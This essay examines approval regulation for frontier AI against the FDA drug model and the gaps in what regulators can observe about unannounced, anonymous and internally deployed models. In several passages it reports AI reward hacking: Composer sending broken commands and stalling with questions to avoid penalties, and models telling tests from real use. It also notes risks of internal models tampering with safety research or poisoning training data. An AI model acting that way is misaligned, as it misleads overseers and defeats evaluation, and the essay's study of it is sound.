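# Observing frontier AI development and deployment, and why approval regulation needs an enforcement regime

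## Approval regulation and the conditions it depends on

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product and get a regulator's consent, based on those tests, before it may take the next step with the product. In the United States, for example, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it based on the results of its trials. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, a policy group, collects proposals to regulate artificial intelligence in a similar way. One came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who asked a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licences. Such proposals assume conditions that hold for drug regulators but may not hold for AI regulators, the first being that the regulator knows the product exists.

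### How developers make and release a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In pre-training, a neural network processes a very large amount of text, code and images, and a training program adjusts the network's parameters (also called weights) until the network predicts such material well. The run uses thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, often for months. Engineers measure its size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some laws attach duties to models above a compute threshold. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. Tests during development include benchmarks, which measure what the model can do, and red teaming, in which people or other programs try to provoke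 harmful behaviour.

A developer's own staff may use a model for programming and research well before any customer has access, even if the developer never releases it. This is internal deployment. External deployment makes the model available to outsiders and takes two main forms. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A model with published weights is called open-weight.

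### Testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the most careful account of what approval would mean for such models. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has also written a history of the FDA. The paper defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before some later activity, such as releasing a product, and uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead with all or part of that activity. An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), tied the regulator's veto to marketing. The broader definition matters for AI because a regulator might want a veto over a large training run or internal deployment, before there is a product to sell.

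Required testing and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. A regulator that can refuse approval has leverage over how firms test, since a firm that runs a trial badly may be turned down. The regulator also tends to set a higher bar for launching a product than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell observe that most of the regime's cost comes from this testing rather than from the final decision.

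Several other instruments resemble approval and often appear alongside it in AI policy. A registration rule requires a developer to tell an authority that a model exists. A disclosure duty also requires the developer to publish or hand over information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but it gave no official the power to hold back a model because of those results. An audit is carried out by an outside examiner, whose findings are not binding unless another rule makes them so. Conformity assessment is closer to approval because it happens before a product reaches the market, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems. It checks whether a system meets standards written in advance, but for many systems the provider makes that judgement itself, and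 no regulator weighs the evidence and decides. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court makes a firm pay for it.

Even the FDA does not require approval for everything it regulates. It inspects food producers, as Carpenter notes, but food generally needs no permission to go on sale. Approval also does not replace other regulatory tools. Makers of approved drugs remain liable for the harm they cause, and according to the AI Now Institute, lawsuits can reveal information that the approval process missed.

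### A drug's path through the FDA

A 1906 law let the federal government inspect and remove drugs already on the market, but not veto them beforehand. Congress added review before marketing in 1938, after a poisonous elixir had killed more than a hundred people, and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

Drug development today starts in the laboratory, where the FDA may not observe it at all. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* rules exempt a drug meant solely for test tubes and laboratory animals from the trial requirements, provided that the company ships it under certain conditions. The FDA starts observing development when someone proposes to give the drug to a person.

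Before testing a drug in people, the company, called the sponsor, must file an investigational new drug application, or IND. FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research, lists the contents: animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed trials and the results of any earlier research on people. The sponsor must then wait thirty days, after which the trials may begin unless the FDA objects. If it objects, it issues a clinical hold, and nobody may give the drug to a new subject until the agency lifts the hold. The sponsor therefore does not need the FDA's explicit approval at this stage, though it does later.

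By the time of the first dose, a fair number of people besides the FDA and the sponsor's own staff could confirm that a trial exists. An ethics board must approve each trial plan, and every doctor who runs a trial signs a statement that names the hospital, the laboratories and the board.

Trials normally run in three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to perhaps 20 to 80 people, mostly to learn how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests it on up to a few hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 tests it on several hundred to a few thousand patients and takes one to four years by the FDA's estimate. About 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, about a third from Phase 2 and 25 to 30% from Phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three phases. During the trials, the sponsor may not sell the drug commercially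 or test-market it.

During the trials, the sponsor sees more than the FDA does, and sees it earlier. Doctors report serious adverse events to the sponsor immediately. Once the sponsor determines that a reaction is serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug, it has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has 7 days from first hearing of it. It also files a yearly report that includes a list of every subject who died. FDA officers may ask to see, copy and verify the underlying records.

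Carpenter and Ezell slightly overstate how closely the regulator follows trials when they write that it does so on roughly the same schedule as the firm, though with less precision. When the FDA announced its first two real-time trials in April 2026, run by AstraZeneca and Amgen, its commissioner, Marty Makary, complained that under the usual arrangement "key data signals can take years to reach the FDA." Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026) reported that even the new plan gives the agency only high-level signals about safety and effect, not every patient's data. The FDA does know early on that a trial is under way, how the sponsor designed it and whether it is doing people serious harm.

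If the results look good, the sponsor compiles a new drug application. The Code of Federal Regulations' *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* gives the FDA 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. A team that includes a physician, a statistician and a pharmacologist then reviews it while inspectors visit trial sites. The FDA says this review usually takes 6 to 10 months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, the team looks at the drug's safety and effectiveness, the proposed label and the manufacturing methods. The agency then sends either an approval letter or a "complete response" letter, which leaves the drug unapproved. The sponsor may not market the drug until the date of approval, however long the agency takes.

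The amount of evidence the dossier must contain has been changing. For decades the FDA generally expected two rigorous studies. In February 2026 its leaders made one study the default, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). The article also reported that the FDA had already approved roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the previous five years on a single study. The public learns the results later than the agency does. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, the average delay before results appeared publicly exceeded the one-year legal limit.

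The FDA continues to regulate drugs after approving them. Its *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* explains that the agency inspects how companies handle reports of harm because trials are small relative to the population that will eventually take a drug, and some problems appear only in wide use. The agency also inspects factories and can order further trials. A company generally needs the FDA's approval before changing a drug's formulation, label or dosage. The AI Now Institute judges the agency to be much weaker at this stage than before launch, when the company still needs approval to sell the drug, and sponsors often leave promised follow-up studies unfinished.

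### What makes the drug regime workable

Carpenter and Ezell draw six conditions from this case. One is that the regulator needs an identifiable product. In drug law that product is the molecule, more than the firm, and the law defines its boundary through categories such as "investigational new drug". Hospitals that test the same molecule are testing the same product, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients.

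Approval regulation also needs identifiable firms. Developing a drug is expensive, and the companies that do it are mostly well known, even when they contract out much of the work.

Approval regulation requires risks to be measurable. A new drug could go wrong in countless ways, but regulators know which harms to check for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and toxicologists have long-established ways to detect liver damage, grade its severity and estimate its probability. Drug trials are also large enough for ordinary statistics to apply.

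The regulator must be able to tell whether a legally required trial took place. The IND makes this possible, with help from the hospitals, research funders and statisticians whom a sponsor can hardly avoid involving. Development must also be observable, so that a firm cannot make and sell a drug unnoticed. The last condition is an industry structure that supports the others. There are many drug firms, but still a manageable number, and far fewer work on any one disease. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an oligopoly, an industry with a few dominant firms, though they concede that this is unproven.

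Much of the visibility of drug development comes from parties with no duty to enforce drug law. Insurers pay for treatment only if the patient goes to a recognised provider and the drug is on the insurer's formulary, its list of covered medicines. A company that hid its drug from the regulator would therefore lose most of its paying customers. Prescribers are another barrier because they hold licences and are accountable to their profession. Both prescribers and insurers can reject even an approved drug if they think it is useless. Patents make firms more visible too, because someone must claim the molecule for the drug to be protected when it reaches the market. They also make new drugs more profitable than old ones, which gives a company with several products in development a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one.

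Drug approval doesn't control everything people take for their health. People take supplements that no regulator has approved, and some grow their own cannabis. But it is very hard to run a business on the scale of a major drug without approval.

### Scope, observability and enforceability in AI

When they turn to frontier AI, Carpenter and Ezell regroup these conditions under three headings.

Scope concerns what and whom the regulator approves. Unlike a drug molecule, a model can change after approval. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can alter what it does, and so can scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps. Drug law covers changes in dose, but there is no settled rule for when a modified AI model becomes a new product that needs fresh approval. The companies that deploy a model often did not train it, and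 they may lack the expertise or inside information to test it properly. Timing is also harder to settle for AI. A failed drug does no harm in storage, but someone could steal an unreleased model's weights and run them, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether certain kinds of development should require approval, as well as release. The FDA's checkpoint at the first human dose has no obvious equivalent for AI, because a developer's staff may use a model from an early stage.

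Observability generally means how far people outside the developer can learn that a model exists, what it can do, how the developer tested it and how people use it. Under that heading, Carpenter and Ezell mainly discuss the tests and the means of checking them. For AI, nobody has the equivalent of the liver test. Some harms can be named but not given a probability, and others nobody has yet imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that regulators apply to financial firms. Before the 2008 crisis, those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. If anything, the comparison makes AI oversight look better than it is, because banks are among the most closely watched organisations in the world. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

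Enforceability is how far a regulator can detect breaches of a rule and impose consequences that make compliance the better choice. Carpenter and Ezell class hidden development and development abroad as enforceability problems, because a veto has no effect on a model that developers never submit to the regulator. The two headings overlap here because a regulator must detect a breach before it can punish it.

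AI has a few of the conditions that support drug approval. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, the leading developers are few and well known, and the computing power they need may leave traces. Most of the other conditions are missing. No insurer restricts users to a list of approved models, and no licensed professional has to prescribe one. Developers can protect their weights and methods by keeping them secret, so they have less need for patents, which would disclose them. The AI Now Institute finds no control over entry to the AI market comparable to the FDA's control over drugs. It also doubts that approval suits general-purpose models, because a regulator cannot assess safety and effectiveness across uses that nobody can list in advance. It thinks the FDA's methods fit particular applications better.

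Missing institutions can develop, and in medicine several of them developed because of regulation. The law created the category of investigational drug, and regulated firms set up compliance departments whose paperwork makes them easier to observe. AI companies are hard to observe partly because governments have left them largely unregulated. The objection about measurement is harder to answer, because regulators will not learn how likely a catastrophe is from a new reporting duty alone. Carpenter and Ezell rank this mismatch, together with weak enforceability, as the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI, but they reject the idea that the poor fit is an "impossibility result". Even if the conditions are absent now, policy or changes in the industry may create them later, and Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn from lighter rules in the meantime.

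### Unannounced and undeclared models

A model is unannounced if its developer has not made its existence public, and undeclared if its developer has not reported it to a regulator entitled to know of it. Drug law distinguishes the two. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), the FDA will not disclose that an investigational new drug application (IND) exists unless its existence is already public. FindLaw still listed the rule in the same words in January 2025. A sponsor can therefore declare a drug to the agency, with the full plan for its trials, and begin those trials while the drug remains unannounced and unknown to competitors.

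Conversely, a model can be announced but undeclared. A small developer might publish an open-weight model and never file the report that the law required. Approval regulation can tolerate a great deal of commercial secrecy, as long as developers disclose to the regulator what they keep from the public. An undeclared model escapes it altogether, because the developer has not asked for a decision and the regulator does not know there is one to make.

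## What a regulator can fail to see

A regulator needs to answer six separate questions: whether the developer exists, whether the model exists, what the model can do, whether the developer tested it as required, how people use it (including staff), and whether it has changed since the tests. A regulator that has never heard of a model cannot ask for its test results, and one that knows about the model may still not know the answers to the last four questions.

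### From the developer's name to the model's current state

A regulator can know which companies develop frontier AI without knowing which models they have. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI signed in December 2025, requires large developers to register with a state office. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the register will show officials which companies to regulate but not which systems those companies run internally. A power to demand code or model weights has the same weakness, because officials must know that a model exists before they can ask for it.

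Officials may misjudge a model's abilities even if they know that it exists and how large it is. An anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared online in March 2026 with a listed size of a trillion parameters. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* quoted one user who linked it to V4, the next model expected from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and another who said it was on par with Llama 3, which Meta had released about two years earlier.

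Outsiders can settle much of that disagreement by testing a model on their own tasks, but their results do not show which tests the developer ran before release or what it found. Even a regulator that knows which tests are due may not get them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of the follow-up studies that companies promised for drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments.

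A completed test covers only some of the ways people might use a model. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often give their own staff a version with fewer safeguards than the one they sell. Staff may also let it write code into internal systems, launch training runs and call other models. Tests of the customer version may reveal little about the risks of this internal use.

All of these answers can go out of date when the developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools. The regulator may then have accurate records of a version that is no longer in use.

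### Transparency and verification

Transparency is what a developer chooses to disclose about its models, and verification is checking those disclosures. Observability depends on both, and on what outsiders can learn without the developer's help. A regulator can receive regular reports and still be unable to tell whether they are accurate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both provide for confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its models. Kwon and Casper note that officials will get these summaries without the underlying evaluation data, and that neither law gives officials an independent way to check them.

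An examiner can only verify claims that someone has made. Checking the benchmark scores in a report can show that one is wrong, but it will not reveal a model that the developer left out of the report.

### Five states of a regulator's knowledge

Carpenter and Ezell describe five situations a regulator might be in. In the best one, it sees the developer, the models and all the tests, and the tests are informative. Each of the other four lacks something, and they need different remedies.

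A regulator may know about a developer but see only some of its tests. A company could run twenty tests, for example, and submit only the fifteen with reassuring results. The regulator could fix much of this by requiring developers to file their test plans in advance, as drug sponsors do, and then submit every result. Carpenter and Ezell add that some developers may not keep detailed records of their internal tests, so the rule would also need to require record-keeping.

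A regulator may also have full information about the original model but not see a modified version. If the original developer made the changes, a reporting rule can work, provided that it says which changes count. Such a rule works much less well for open-weight models, because thousands of people may download the weights and the regulator has no list of them. The regulator would then need a way to detect the riskier versions. It could also require testers to fine-tune the original model before approval, to learn how easily someone could make it dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell mention early research on models that resist harmful modification, but they leave open how far it will solve the problem.

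The regulator may also never see the developer or its models. A reporting duty brings in developers who intend to obey the law, including some who would not otherwise have known that it applied to them. But a firm willing to skip approval will probably skip the report too, so the regulator needs evidence from other sources, such as a computing provider that notices a very large training run. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in using legal powers to identify these firms. To show that the law covers a developer, officials may need to know how much training compute it used or what its models can do, but they cannot compel the developer to tell them until they have shown that the law covers it.

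In the remaining situation, the regulator sees every test, but the tests miss dangerous behaviour. The regulator then needs better tests, because neither more reporting nor better detection of hidden models would help. Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why a test can mislead. For instance, the test questions may have been in the training data, or training may have produced a model that behaves well under test and differently in real use. Federico Cassano, who led research on a coding model, Composer 2, describes something similar in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says the model can sometimes tell a simulated setting from a real one, and then tries tricks to earn a higher score. Cassano was talking about training rather than safety tests, but evaluators use simulated settings too. The regulator cannot easily tell this situation from the best one, because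 in both the file is complete and the results look good.

The scheme groups hidden models with hidden developers, although a well-known company can have a model that the regulator has never heard of. This case matters a great deal for internal deployment. It is an easier problem than a hidden company because the regulator knows where the offices are and whom to question. If the law gives it the power, the regulator can also demand a list of models and send inspectors to check it. The scheme also leaves out how models are used. A regulator could see every model and every informative test and still not know that a company had put one of the models in charge of its servers.

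### Public models with no named developer

On 20 August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to models from many companies. OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha*, said that an outside provider had developed the model and had chosen to remain anonymous. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the provider had capacity for 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, according to a coding tool that offered the model free. The provider also kept users' prompts, although users did not know who it was.

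Anyone could measure what Ox Alpha did, and some people tried to work out who had made it. The Chinese-language news report *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*, by 李, describes how the researcher Ben Davis compared it with known models. When Ox Alpha split 25 prompts into tokens, its counts differed by a constant 75 from those of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Its token counts for four test videos exactly matched those of another Z.ai model. Davis said he was 99% certain that Ox Alpha came from Z.ai. Constantin reported that a competing analysis of how the model split text pointed to Microsoft.

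Davis was right. Z.ai soon confirmed that Ox Alpha was its GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August. Such guesses can also be wrong. Many people thought Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's, but it turned out to come from the phone and car maker Xiaomi, as Baptista reported for Reuters in *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. According to NDTV, Hunter Alpha did not identify its creator when asked, and replied that it knew only its name, its size and how much text it could take in.

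Anonymous previews have become fairly common. Hindustan Times' *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* lists ByteDance, Sea and Alibaba among the companies that launched models in 2026 without claiming them at first. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, adds that OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA have used similar tests on OpenRouter.

The public could use Ox Alpha and only its developer was secret, so it does not fit neatly into the category of unannounced models. Its anonymity also did not make it undeclared. For a regulator, a secret developer is mostly a reporting problem. A rule could require developers to report the names under which they release models, or require platforms to record who supplies each one. OpenRouter had to send its users' requests somewhere, so officials with the power to question it would have had a better starting point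 than Davis did.

### Products with an undisclosed base model

A regulator may know who makes a product without knowing where the model inside it came from. In March 2026, Cursor, which sells a coding tool, launched Composer 2 without saying that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a user found out within hours by routing the tool's traffic through a program on their own computer and reading the model's internal identifier, which included "kimi-k2p5". Cursor soon confirmed the connection, and a co-founder said that leaving it out had been a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model under a commercial arrangement. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 as the base of both versions in its later announcement, *Composer 2.5*.

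Someone could have confirmed every benchmark score in the original announcement without learning about Kimi. The user succeeded because Cursor had left the identifier readable, probably by mistake. The previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of inspection, and Cursor quickly blocked it again.

Carpenter and Ezell worry that a regulator could see an original model and miss a modified version of it. The reverse happened with Composer 2, which the public saw without knowing it was built on Kimi K2.5. A regulator would want to know the base model because a weakness found in Kimi K2.5 might also exist in Composer 2 and in any other product with the same base. Without that information, the regulator could not combine test results and incident reports from related products.

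The regulator would also have to decide how far earlier tests still applied. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi K2.5, and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. The *Composer 2 technical report* describes further pre-training on code-heavy data, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards the model for successful attempts. After that much extra training, tests of Kimi K2.5 could not replace tests of Composer 2, though a duty to name the base model would help the regulator find relevant evidence.

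### Models without a fixed version or a launch date

Cursor also retrains Composer on its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, it could release more than 400 versions in three months. Before each release, Cursor runs its own tests to check that the model has not become significantly worse.

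The method has produced behaviour that Cursor did not want. At one stage, the company discarded training examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool, so these failures never lowered its score. Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the scoring did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the training. Neither was dangerous, but a regulator that had approved an earlier version would not have known about them unless Cursor reported them.

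No agency could give each of 400 versions the months of review that a new drug gets. It would have to approve a range of changes and require a new decision when the model moved outside that range. Kwon and Casper show how a developer could exceed such a limit without breaking any rule. In their example, a company assesses an internal model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more, yet the company has judged each change too small to report. One answer is to make the developer compare the current model with the last version the regulator assessed, rather than with the previous day's. Small changes would then be counted together, although the regulator would still need tests good enough to detect the difference.

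Kwon and Casper argue that an internal model can pass from experiment to routine use without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. A few researchers might try it on their own code, and six months later most of the engineers might depend on it, with several teams running variants they have trained for themselves. A rule that applies only at launch may therefore never take effect. Outsiders also get none of the signals that follow a public launch, when customers complain, journalists write about the product and competitors examine it.

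A regulator could choose a different trigger, such as how many employees use the model or whether it has permission to change important systems. Companies can record both, and inspectors could check the records. But the developer may be the only one who knows that the model has met the trigger until an inspector arrives or an employee reports it.

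## Why a developer may keep a model unannounced

Most of a developer's reasons for keeping a model unannounced have little to do with escaping regulation. Several are reasons to delay selling the model, which a developer can do while still disclosing that it exists. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report of more than 240 pages on a model it had decided not to offer to the general public.

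### Reasons to keep quiet

Keeping a model unannounced can protect a developer's lead over competitors. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider how reports on internal models could tip off a rival to a new pre-training run long before the release, or show it how a company divides its computing power between customers and its own research. A rival that saw a large shift towards internal research might feel that it had to do the same.

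In September 2026, a rumour helped set off a reaction of this kind. OpenAI's staff heard on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company then began working on all the open problems, partly because of the rumour and partly because a new internal model was performing so well. The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University.

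A company may also gain more from using a model than from selling it. At the start of 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* openly speculated that this was true of OpenAI. Developers have since published figures on how useful their internal models are. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It wants an automated researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's filing for its share offering as a business plan that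 depends on AI improving AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

Internal use doesn't require secrecy, though. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI publicly described how models speed up the company's own work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called at the same time for a slower pace and mandatory safety rules. Companies have more reason to hide their methods, such as where in the training process they use a model. Charnock and colleagues think that a high-level public summary would reveal little about those methods, and that companies could give regulators the details in confidence.

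Fear of theft is another motive. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns of hackers working for foreign states, employees with access, and people who might take a job under a false identity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company has also delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security, a spokesperson told the news site Axios (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). The link between fear of theft and keeping a model unannounced is more speculative. A thief might not look for a model that nobody has mentioned, but a capable spy would probably assume that every leading developer has a better model than the ones it sells.

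Safety worries have a clearer record of delaying releases. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It let organisations that maintain important software use the model for defensive work only. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and used by a limited group of staff. The staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and better monitoring. In November, Mills found that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Some of the debate inside the companies was about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

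If the companies did that, the models that worried their own staff most would also be the hardest for outsiders to examine. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The failures OpenAI found in July support this, because they appeared while employees were using the model.

A model can also cost too much to sell. In draft announcements that leaked in March 2026, Anthropic described Mythos as very expensive to run and said it wanted to make the model much more efficient before any general release. The company seems to have had a similar problem in 2024 with Claude 3.5 Opus, which never went on sale. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes a Bloomberg report that the model beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost should have allowed. Heavy internal use can still make sense at such prices. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated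 that the text OpenAI's agents generated in their attempt on the Millennium problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest model on sale. The agents used an internal model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what it costs to run.

A developer may not yet have a finished product to announce. Anthropic had drafted the same announcement under two names, Mythos and Capybara. OpenAI was still training its mathematics model when the model's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version partway through. A developer can fairly call such a model unfinished even though its staff already rely on it for serious work.

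Finally, some legal duties begin only at release, so a developer could postpone them by keeping a model internal. Kwon and Casper explain that in the EU, the detailed report on a general-purpose model is due when the developer places it on the market. Charnock and colleagues add that a company might not want to admit how long its models work without human supervision, because regulators could take an interest. Nobody has shown that a developer held a model back for either reason, and one that did would be unlikely to say so. The income lost by holding a model back would probably be much larger than the cost of writing a report.

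### Reasons to announce

The income from selling a model is the main pressure to release it. Anthropic tells investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The company describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as part of staying at the frontier. thezvi puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and partly blames a slower third quarter on models that customers liked less than its rivals'. A company in that position can't easily leave a saleable model unused. In June 2026, two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of trusted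 partners.

Wang and Soni report that valuations in the industry can change with each model release. That gives a company a reason to talk about a model, though it may want to choose when. In March, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would time their strongest models around their planned share offerings.

The evidence on recruitment is thinner. Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its business risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A visible lead presumably helps a company hire and keep researchers, but this is an inference from that listed risk.

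The desire for scientific credit encourages disclosure, and this effect is much better documented. A company that wants credit for a discovery has to explain how it made it, and in 2026 OpenAI repeatedly did so by mentioning a model that nobody else could use. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported in February that an internal model had attempted ten research-level problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* reported that in August the company confirmed the name Astra while announcing that an internal version had solved ten open problems. The Navier–Stokes announcement followed in September, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covered the resulting argument about priority. OpenAI also gave a public-interest reason for disclosure, saying that people ought to know how fast AI is progressing.

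A company that wants credit for its results also has a reason to publish details. OpenAI said in September that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, but didn't say which ones. Some mathematicians objected that they couldn't check the claim, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI released the manuscripts in October.

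A company that sells shares to the public must disclose the risks to its investors. Anthropic warns in its filing that its models now contribute to its own research, and that progress could outrun its ability to evaluate and safeguard new ones. Investors learn from this that internal use matters to the business, but a company can give such a warning without identifying any particular model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also had a draft months before the public could read the filing; Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted one confidentially.

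Together, these pressures discourage companies from hiding a finished commercial model for long. They are much weaker for a research prototype that the company never intends to sell. They could also weaken for commercial models if companies found another way to earn money from them. Mills describes one idea, in which companies keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders access through products for business, science and other fields.

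### How internal deployment differs from a release

Stix and colleagues (2025) and Kwon and Casper define an internal deployment as one where the system is available exclusively within its developer. Charnock and colleagues object to "exclusively" and count any model that does privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's infrastructure, even if outsiders can use it too. For example, under the narrower definition, Mythos Preview stopped being an internal deployment once partners had access, although Anthropic's staff could keep using it for exactly the same work.

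Companies train the models they sell to refuse harmful requests and add filters to catch what gets through. For research, they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper explain that companies accept the extra risk because they control the environment and the users are employees rather than anonymous customers.

Employees and customers also have different permissions. A customer normally reaches a model through an interface that limits, meters and logs each request, while an employee may be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour) or change which tools the model can use. Someone with that access could make the model cause harm, either deliberately or by accident through badly written instructions. When several models pass work to one another, they may also behave in ways that no test of a single model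 would reveal.

A company can use an unannounced model for higher-stakes work. It could have its best model analyse detailed records of customer behaviour, which it would never let an outsider's model do, or use it to help develop its successor. Stix and colleagues warn that a model with access to weights and training systems could exploit that access, and that a few insiders could gain a great deal of power from a model nobody else has. Charnock and colleagues add that a model with the wrong goals could tamper with safety research or poison the data used to train the next model.

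Very little of this is visible from outside, because the people who notice an internal model's faults work for the company that owns it. Outsiders may see products improve faster, but they can't tell whether the cause is an internal model, more chips or better engineers. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. Outsiders mostly learn what the company chooses to tell them about an internal AI model, unless a document leaks, an employee talks or the model affects someone else's computers, all of which happened in 2026.

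### How unreleased models became known in 2026

Anthropic first made an early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February. Before doing so, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, which it had never done before, because it was worried about damage to its own systems. The public found out about the model roughly a month later, when Fortune reported on nearly 3,000 internal documents that a wrong setting in Anthropic's content management system had left open to anyone. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with selected customers, and copies of the draft announcements appeared to be circulating online by 27 March, as The Decoder recounts. Anthropic formally announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

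Before formally announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had given it to external testers as well as to the customers. The testers included government organisations, and Anthropic used their results in its risk assessment. At least some officials therefore knew of the model before the announcement, though perhaps not before the leak.

OpenAI revealed its mathematics model itself, and much faster. The company had been training the model since 28 August and set it to work on the Millennium problems on 1 September. Its agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, and OpenAI told the public on 8 September, a week after the model started on the problems. Mink (2026), in *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem*, pointed out that GPT-6 Astra had then been on sale for less than a week. OpenAI had contacted Alpöge and Buckmaster shortly before the announcement to offer to make it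 jointly.

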